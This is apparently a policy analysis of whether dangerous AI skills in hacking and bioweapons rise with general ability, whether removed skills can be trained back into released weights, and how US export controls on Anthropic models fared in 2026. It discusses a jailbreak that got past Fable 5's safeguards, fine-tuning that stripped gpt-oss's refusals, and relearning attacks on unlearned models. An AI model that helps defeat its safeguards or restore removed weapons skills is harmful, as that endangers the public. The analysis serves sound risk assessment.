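Researchers can use test scores to check the middle version of the bundling argument, that training for general ability also raises dangerous ability. If it is right, the models that are best at ordinary work should also be the most dangerous, and leaving dangerous tasks out of training should make a model only slightly safer. People who think dangerous skills can be left out expect the omission to make a model much safer.

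### One factor behind many scores

A language model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at general knowledge too. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in people since 1904, which they measure with factor analysis. This method separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each one, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains. A test's loading is its correlation with the shared factor. If a test has a loading of 0.9, the factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance between models on that test.

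*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes. Each benchmark might measure a separate ability, so that a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on another, or a single ability might explain all the variation in scores except noise. Recent results are much closer to the single-ability extreme. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

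Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare. All 28 correlations between them were positive, and they averaged 0.82. For the 19 models with complete scores on a core set of five benchmarks, a single component explained 90% of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60% typical in tests of people.

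If two tests are linked only through the shared factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. An average correlation of 0.82 therefore implies loadings of about 0.91, the square root of 0.82. At that level, as in the earlier example with r at 0.9, a very able model would almost never be only average at a particular task by chance.

Older studies found somewhat looser links. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found that comprehension correlated at only 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests.

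All these correlations may overstate the link between dangerous skill and general ability, because later models tend to be better at everything. Phones with better cameras also tend to have faster processors, mostly because both have improved every year. Krakauer accepts that the order of release inflates his figures, and he also analyses each period separately. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length.

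Four models are far too few to establish that drop, as Krakauer says himself. If real, it would suit an exporter, since it implies loadings of only about 0.66. But models were probably also near the maximum score on some of the benchmarks by then. When every model scores above 90% on a test, their scores barely differ, which lowers the test's correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

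A bigger limitation is that none of Krakauer's eight benchmarks tests hacking or weapons biology. They cover subjects such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and short programs. The closest is HumanEval, the programming test. Its link to the general factor is among the strongest, but its correlation with MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, is only 0.04, a figure that may rest on very few models. The factor studies therefore make the middle version plausible but don't test it on a dangerous skill. They also cannot show which of the two causes described earlier makes scores rise together.

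### An index of cyber skill

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures a dangerous skill directly. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch AI's general index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can build exploits, and only one is explicitly about defence. The paper compares each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

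Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is quite uncertain. Some observers had seen no gap. Epoch AI explains that some of them were looking at results for an early internal version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the first benchmarks were too easy to separate the strongest models.

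A jump in cyber skill supports the middle version only if general ability jumped at the same time, which it seems to have done. Anthropic's Mythos models also score above the earlier trend on the company's own index of general ability, adapted from Epoch AI's. However, Anthropic does not express the general jump in months, so it is hard to say whether cyber skill rose by more than would be expected from the rise in general ability.

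The jump was also uneven across cyber skills. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview clearly a large advance in building exploits but is much less sure about finding flaws. The best models had already nearly mastered every public benchmark it knew of for finding flaws, so it looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

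The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners when they tried Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos. However, recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than searching for one.

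Models seem to have become good at finding software flaws before they became good at exploiting them. If these were the same skill, models would have become good at both at the same time. This is further evidence against the strong version of the bundling argument, at least for software security.

### Anthropic's models without cyber training

Anthropic has released several models whose cyber training it deliberately limited, which are the closest thing to a natural experiment. It tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill directly, but the model still succeeded in most of the attacks that Heldt and colleagues set it. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic then withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic says any cyber skill Opus 5 has probably comes from general improvements.

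Mythos 5, released six weeks before Opus 5, is a useful comparison because the two have almost the same general ability. Opus 5 scores 162.1 on Anthropic's index and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

Anthropic tested its models in four main ways, each time with the safeguards off:

- In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model searches about 830 entry points into open-source programs, without hints, for a flaw that it can trigger. It gets the top grade if it can redirect what the program does next.
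- In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes and tries to build an exploit that reads a secret file. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so a success is not yet an attack on an ordinary user's browser.
- ExploitBench uses the 41 Chrome flaws described earlier, with ten attempts at each.
- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, has the model carry out a whole operation against a simulated network, with monitoring systems and simulated employees.

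The figures below come from Anthropic's accounts of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, flaw found and triggered | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, top grade (targets) | – | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | – | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench, full code execution in 410 attempts | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
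| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | – |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 provide the best evidence for the middle version. Anthropic says it withheld cyber training from both, yet Opus 5 found twice as many flaws as Opus 4.8 and produced six times as many Firefox exploits. On ExploitBench, successes rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5. Opus 5 is also much better at coding and long tasks in general, and its hacking improved greatly along with these skills.

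Opus 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, have about the same general ability and find flaws about equally often, but Opus 5 turns far fewer of them into exploits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic says it did this deliberately, by leaving offensive tasks out of training. The OSS-Fuzz result alone would be weak evidence, because two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 about one time in 20, but the Firefox gap is much too large to be luck.

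Three models that differ in exploitation skill all score between 78% and 80% at finding flaws, which may mean that the remaining targets are very hard or faulty. If so, the test has a ceiling, and Mythos 5 could be better at finding flaws than its score suggests.

Opus 5's weakness at exploitation did not last into the next Opus model. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released two months later, in September 2026, equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test the company reported. If Anthropic withheld cyber training again, general progress was enough to close the gap. If it did not withhold that training, the result provides little evidence about the middle version. Anthropic had launched Opus 5 with relatively relaxed restrictions because it lagged in exploitation, but it gave Opus 5.5 the same protections as Fable 5.1, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5,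 Its Most Powerful Model Yet*.

Smaller models remain much weaker at cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that, among three models of the same generation, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of challenges involving multi-stage cyber operations, the mid-range Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and the budget model Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. Haiku 5.5 also achieved full code execution in only four of 410 attempts to exploit Chrome flaws. A supplier could therefore limit the danger by exporting a small model, but the buyer would also lose general ability, as the middle version predicts.

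### Why this is not a clean test

Opus 5's lack of cyber training may not explain the gap in hacking skill between it and Mythos 5. Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to have its hacking skills. If Mythos 5 had no such training either, the gap must have another cause. If it did have some, perhaps through security bugs among its ordinary coding tasks, the gap could be a rough measure of what practice adds.

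Many other differences between the two models could also explain it. They belong to different tiers of Anthropic's range and probably differ in size as well as in training. A single index number can also hide a weakness that matters a great deal for exploits. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi points out that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, a set of several hundred real flaws, when both had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. This looks like a weakness at long tasks, which may have nothing to do with hacking.

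Anthropic also chose the tests, ran most of them and decided which to publish. On ExploitGym, it had the model under test judge whether that model's own exploits had used the intended flaw. The company has commercial reasons to show that Opus 5 is safe enough for wide release and that Mythos 5 is powerful enough to justify special access, and a gap between the two models supports both claims. This makes outside tests more valuable, though it does not make the figures false.

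UK AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and did not find the same gap. Opus 5 completed an attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic defences, it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5, but it once reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model. On an industrial control system, it did slightly better than Mythos 5, but only Mythos Preview has completed that attack. UK AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

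These networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get far into a network through these weaknesses and may never need the kind of exploit that the Firefox test requires. A model that is weaker at browser exploits is therefore not much less useful for breaking into badly run networks, which are common.

The scores also depend on how the tests are run, which matters for the weak version of the argument, that nobody can certify a separation. When testers automatically told Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early on ExploitBench, its average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps towards a complete exploit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's launch figure for Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench was 36.7%. In the later comparison with Opus 5, which used nine of the challenges, Mythos 5 scored 47.0%. An official certifying that a model fell below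 some threshold could get a different answer by choosing different challenges or a longer time limit.

A clean experiment would refine the paired comparison described earlier. A developer would take one pretrained model, give one copy security tasks in its later training and give the other an equal number of ordinary programming tasks, so that both got the same amount of practice. It would repeat this with several sizes of model, and more than once at each size, because identical training runs can produce slightly different models. Outside testers would then allow long attempts and summarise the results as

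exploit skill = a + b × general ability + c × cyber training

where cyber training is 1 for the copies that had it and 0 for the others, and a is a starting level. The middle version predicts a large b and a small c, meaning that exploit skill rises with general ability whether or not the developer trains for it. Supporters of removal expect a larger c. The experiment should also check whether c shrinks as models grow, since leaving out the practice would then help less with each generation.

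Exploit skill rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 while cyber training stayed at or near 0, which suggests that b is far from small. Estimating c from the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would require knowing how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer to the right design and found a modest c, but it covers only one model size and uses a test that only Moonshot has run.

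A leading developer could probably afford the experiment, because it would not require a new pretraining run for each copy. It would not show what happens when the developer also filters the pretraining data. Testing that would require models trained from scratch, like those of Chen and colleagues.

### Biology

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The company treats Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as above the lower threshold and below the higher one.

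These categories are too broad to show how closely dangerous skill follows general ability. Partly out of caution, Anthropic has placed every recent model from Sonnet 4.6 onward above the lower threshold, so models with very different general abilities fall into the same category.

Knowledge of dangerous biology seems to be spread much more evenly across Anthropic's models than skill at building exploits. On a virology test with images, where human experts average 22.1%, Anthropic reports 45% for Sonnet 5, 47% for Opus 4.8, 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5. Mythos 5 was slightly ahead of Opus 5 on a later version of the test, so the order of those two means little. Sonnet 5 scored only 11 points below Mythos 5 in virology, but it never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5 did so 132 times.

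Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also performed similarly at designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied both tasks from unpublished data and scored the results, so neither model can have memorised the answers. Anthropic treats both skills as early signs that a model could help design something harmful.

The models differed more on a longer project. Anthropic asked them to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic cites this as a reason for judging Opus 5 the less dangerous model. Three runs are not many, but the failure resembles Opus 5's trouble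 with longer attempts on ExploitGym. Since the project was harmless, the weakness that made Opus 5 less dangerous also made it less useful for legitimate work.

Experts who work with the models have found less change in dangerous skill between generations than one might expect. Anthropic had specialists rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a biological weapon, on a scale of 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model no better or slightly worse, although it is somewhat more capable in general. They found that it offered few new ideas, produced overconfident plans, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

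An exercise run with Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, is more worrying for anyone hoping to separate useful biology from dangerous biology. Five teams had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, and only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

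This work was defensive, and a poorer country's health or farming ministry would want a model that lets a general biologist do a specialist's job. Anthropic's higher threshold also concerns replacing scarce experts, but to make a weapon. An exporter could perhaps withhold facts about particular pathogens, but would find it much harder to withhold the ability to make up for missing expertise, because the customer is paying for that ability.

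### Where along a task the skills part

In the Firefox results, the three models differ mostly in how often they get from controlling a processor register to completing an exploit. Registers are small stores of the data a processor is working on. Controlling one earns half marks, and a complete exploit earns full marks. Opus 4.8 got at least half marks in 172 of its 250 attempts, Opus 5 in 218 and Mythos 5 in 225. Of those attempts, Opus 4.8 completed the exploit in 13%, Opus 5 in 60% and Mythos 5 in 98%.

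Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are therefore nearly equal up to the point of gaining some control over the crashing program, but Mythos 5 is better at turning that control into a reliable attack. On ExploitBench, too, Opus 5 gets almost as far as Mythos 5 on average (10.1 of 16 steps, compared with 10.8) but completes a quarter fewer exploits.

A model that can find and repair flaws but cannot finish an exploit would be close to ideal for an exporter, since most repairs do not need a finished exploit. But defenders would lose a way to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it was so good at building exploits, which it could use to test suspected flaws. A model without that skill may leave more of the checking to people, and a small foreign agency may not have enough staff to do it.

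In biology, the corresponding division seems to be between knowing the subject and completing a long project. Models with similar knowledge of virology can differ greatly in whether they complete a project.

In both fields, then, much of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may come from persistence over long tasks. If so, the gap could easily close, because customers want models that can finish long tasks and developers work hard to provide them. Anthropic lists long professional work among the improvements in Opus 5.5, which caught up with Mythos 5 in exploitation.

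## Whether a state that holds the weights can restore a removed skill

A dangerous skill may be removed well enough for a public release but not for export to a state. A developer that publishes a model's weights may remove the skill mainly to stop people who have little money and no laboratory. Some of them could train the model further, but few would have the right training data or be able to tell whether the model's answers were correct. A state can have the data and the ability to check the answers, and it can keep trying for months on computers that nobody else sees.

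### What restoration costs

To judge a removal, an exporter needs to compare two costs. Let R be what the recipient would spend to restore the skill to the exported model, and A what it would spend to acquire the skill from nothing, without that model. Then

restoration ratio = R / A

A ratio close to 0 means the removal did little more than hide the skill, while a ratio close to 1 means the weights give the recipient almost no head start.

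Suppose a state would have to spend $50 million to acquire a skill from nothing, and removing the skill costs the exporter $5 million in extra training and lost sales. If restoring the skill costs 1% as much as acquiring it from nothing, the state can restore it for $500,000, so the exporter has given up $5 million to withhold $500,000 worth of help. At 40%, restoring the skill costs $20 million, so the exporter withholds help worth four times what the removal cost. An exporter that values a dollar of withheld help at one dollar would break even at 10%.

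A removal with a ratio of 1% could still make sense for a public release, because few private groups would spend $500,000 to restore the skill. But if a state can download another model that has the skill, A falls to almost nothing, and the exporter withholds almost no help by removing it. The same reasoning applies to time. If a rival is four months behind, a removal that takes a week to undo protects little of the lead, while one that takes three months protects most of it.

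Researchers seldom estimate the full cost of restoring a removed skill. They usually train two models that differ only in whether one subject was removed, then measure how much further training the model without it needs to match the other. Dividing that by the amount of original training gives a rough restoration ratio. The original training is the baseline because a state with no model would have to do all of it. The ratio leaves out staff and data costs.

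### Knowledge that the model never had

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of whether the effects of data filtering survive further training. EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology.

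The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about biology related to weapons. Such multiple-choice questions can be easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second test they did not show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

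The researchers then trained the models further on text about the removed subject. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, at which point the test ended.

That is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering for less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the lost performance had returned by the end of the test, but EleutherAI describes the models as resistant up to that point. The exact cost is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be many thousands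 of times higher to be a serious expense for a state.

EleutherAI also doubts that 10,000 steps is enough protection, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little more money. It expects data to be the main obstacle. The documents and tests it used cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A recipient without such material has to pay for it whether it restores the skill or trains its own model, which raises the restoration ratio. A state with an old weapons programme may already have the material in its archives.

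Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, trained protein language models of up to 3 billion weights, some with viral proteins in the data and some without. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. Biologists use them, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models perform worse on viral proteins and almost the same on other proteins.

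Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost no more than about $80. In a smaller model, restoring skill with the proteins of the most worrying viruses took about a third as much computation as restoring it for unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Maiwald and colleagues caution that they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

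### Why hidden knowledge returns faster

Unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a finished model, has generally held up worse than filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because models of that size know too little about weapons to test usefully. A model trained with individual medical words removed needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model trained with whole medical documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much, so filtering's advantage depends a good deal on the filter.

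A likely explanation is that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, describes safety training as often acting like a "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. A model trained on thousands of virology papers has formed representations of the subject, and a little further training can bring them back into use, whereas a model never trained on those papers would have to learn the subject.

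This would also explain why unlearned knowledge can return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data tends to restore what a model has unlearned. Similarly, EleutherAI found that training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles was enough to undo a safeguard added after training, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. A foreign health ministry that adapts an unlearned model to its own language could therefore restore a dangerous skill without meaning to, even if the licence forbids restoring it.

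Newer unlearning methods have reduced this problem but not solved it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method that reduces how much biology and cybersecurity knowledge returns after retraining. *BLADE* (2026) presents another that hides knowledge well, but reports that it works less well when someone retrains the model on the forgotten material. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its lowest rating for technological readiness to models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock dangerous capabilities. That rating is for ideas without even a working prototype.

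Suppression can work better if it starts early. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained the model, at intervals throughout pretraining, to become worse at predicting some of them. They measured how much medical text a model with about a billion weights needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. After filtering alone, it needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Adding unlearning to the filtering raised this only to 150,000, while suppression throughout pretraining raised it to 2.1 million. Perhaps the repeated suppression stops the model from forming representations that later training could revive.

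The table compares these results, with the last column calculated from the published figures.

| Subject removed | Weights in the model | Method | Further training to catch up | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology | 6.9 billion | Filtering | About 305 million tokens (end of test) | About 0.06% |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | Filtering | Under 1.4 billion tokens | Under 0.5% |
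| Medicine | 1 billion | Filtering | 100,000 tokens | 0.0005% |
| Medicine | 1 billion | Filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 tokens | 0.0007% |
| Medicine | 1 billion | Filtering and suppression during pretraining | 2.1 million tokens | 0.01% |

The medicine figures are probably too low to compare directly with the first row. They measure the point at which a model predicts medical text as well as its unfiltered counterpart, which may come well before it can answer medical questions equally well. Still, every share in the table is under 1%, far below the 10% at which the exporter in the earlier example would break even. A recipient that already has the data keeps most of the head start, even against the best of these methods.

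### Whether larger models relearn faster

These models are all much smaller than the ones states want to import. A leading model is probably at least a hundred times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. If more capable models relearn a missing subject more easily, the bundling argument gets stronger as models improve.

Larger models usually learn faster from the same text, but filtering also leaves them further behind their unfiltered counterparts. If the gap doubles and learning becomes 50% faster, for example, catching up takes a third longer. At 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford's best filter left a model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) also found that the gap widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

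Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more data to catch up. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in language models, where larger models needed less further training as a share of their original training. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for filtering alone show the same trend as Rathi and Radford's. As their models grew ninefold, the amount of medical text needed to catch up fell from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens. Because the larger model was also pretrained on about nine times as much text, the restoration ratio fell about twelvefold.

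The results disagree partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of original training, while the other two teams gave larger models more. The subjects may also matter. A language model that has learned biology and chemistry already has much of what it needs to learn medicine, and a larger one has learned more of both. The protein models seem to have had less to build on, since their skill with each viral family came mainly from data on that family.

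If that explanation is right, larger models should relearn a skill more easily when it is close to their general abilities. Exploit-building is close to ordinary programming, so its removal would probably become less durable with scale than the removal of isolated facts about a pathogen. But nobody has shown this, and projecting either trend from a model with a billion weights to a leading model would be little better than a guess.

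Roland and colleagues tested the removal of cybersecurity, as well as virology and nuclear physics, using a form of gradient routing that stores each subject in its own removable part of the network. After they deleted a part, retraining the model on that subject was about as hard as retraining a model whose training data had been filtered, and harder than retraining one that had undergone unlearning. However, they allowed only about half a million tokens of further training and expect partial recovery with substantially more, which a state could easily carry out. Their cybersecurity data also consisted of research papers, so the experiment does not show how easily a state could restore practical skill at building exploits.

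### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined adversary could make gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, before publishing its weights in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers assumed an adversary with good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They played that adversary using OpenAI's own training methods.

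The model almost never refused requests anymore, and it kept its general abilities. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests but did worse on the others. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

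Training for cyberattacks had much less effect. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model never completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached its "High" risk threshold in either field.

The study shows how dangerous OpenAI could make gpt-oss, but it provides little evidence of how hard it is to restore a removed skill. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model without that cut, so very little skill seems to have been missing. Wallace and colleagues also did not train gpt-oss on the filtered-out documents, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further. An exporter worried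 about a foreign weapons laboratory would want that test, with the laboratory's own material added to the training data.

The weak cyber result is also less reassuring than it was in 2025. The researchers blamed most failures on general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Developers have since made models much better at long tasks, and by August 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. The study therefore fits the middle version of the bundling argument fairly well. Specialised training added little while general ability was low, but it might add much more to a model without those weaknesses.

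### The Chinese models with reduced cyber ability

The models that Tencent and Moonshot released in November 2026 would make a better test than small research models, because they are large and useful and were deliberately made weaker at hacking. Ding and Anderson's report on the releases mentions no outside test, and the developers' own figures are for the models as released, so they do not show how quickly further training could restore the skill.

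Moonshot removed security material only from the later stages of training, so the skill would probably be faster to restore in Kimi K3.1 Pro than to build in a model never trained on such material.

Moonshot could check this by training K3.1 Pro and the version made without the precautions further in the same way, then measuring how soon the 9.5-point gap between them closes. Outsiders cannot easily repeat that comparison without the second version, but they can download Hy4's weights, train the model further and measure how much work it takes to match an unrestricted model such as GLM-5.3. A foreign intelligence service could do the same and would have little reason to publish the result.

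## Whether limits on access hold against a foreign state

A supplier that keeps a model's weights to itself need not worry that the recipient will train a removed skill back in, but it must control who uses the model. A foreign state can use false names, work through companies in other countries and keep every answer it gets.

There is now some evidence of how well limits on access work against foreign states. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its best models. Anthropic had earlier caught what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using one of its models for espionage, and American developers accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy their models.

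### The order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

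On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

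The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy and Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

Nationality is a poor guide to that danger. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, lost access to Fable 5. It sued the government, and Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, the rule would have kept out Legion's Canadian developers and let in a Chinese intelligence officer with a convincing American identity.

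Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn from everyone, not just foreigners, and knew that a ban on foreigners would achieve this. An official had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. If Transformer is right, the order shows that a government can recall a hosted model, but it is a poor test of whether a supplier can serve one country and exclude another.

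On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, restoring access for more than 100 companies and institutions (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). In effect, the government stopped screening individuals by nationality and began to rely on their employers. That rule is more workable, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

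Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. Mythos 5 at first returned only for American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign partners in cyber defence had to wait.

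### Whether the danger was particular to Fable

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky.

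Anthropic later tested its claim on other models. Several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 withheld very little of what had alarmed the government, because China already had Kimi K2.7. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model. An official could reasonably worry that someone would extend the technique to the much stronger abilities in the same weights. Anthropic replies that the technique was narrow, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It says CAISI's researchers agree that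 both the old and new safeguards are extremely strong. Anthropic is an interested party, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

The two sides also disagreed about how imperfect a safeguard may be. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer, and warns that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. This is a fair point about public releases, but the concession also matters for exports, because a foreign intelligence service can spend months looking for a jailbreak that Anthropic's testers missed.

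In a 2026 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo), four members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer or already present in unrestricted models, including open-weight ones. They also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

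Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department's export office, BIS, to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation.

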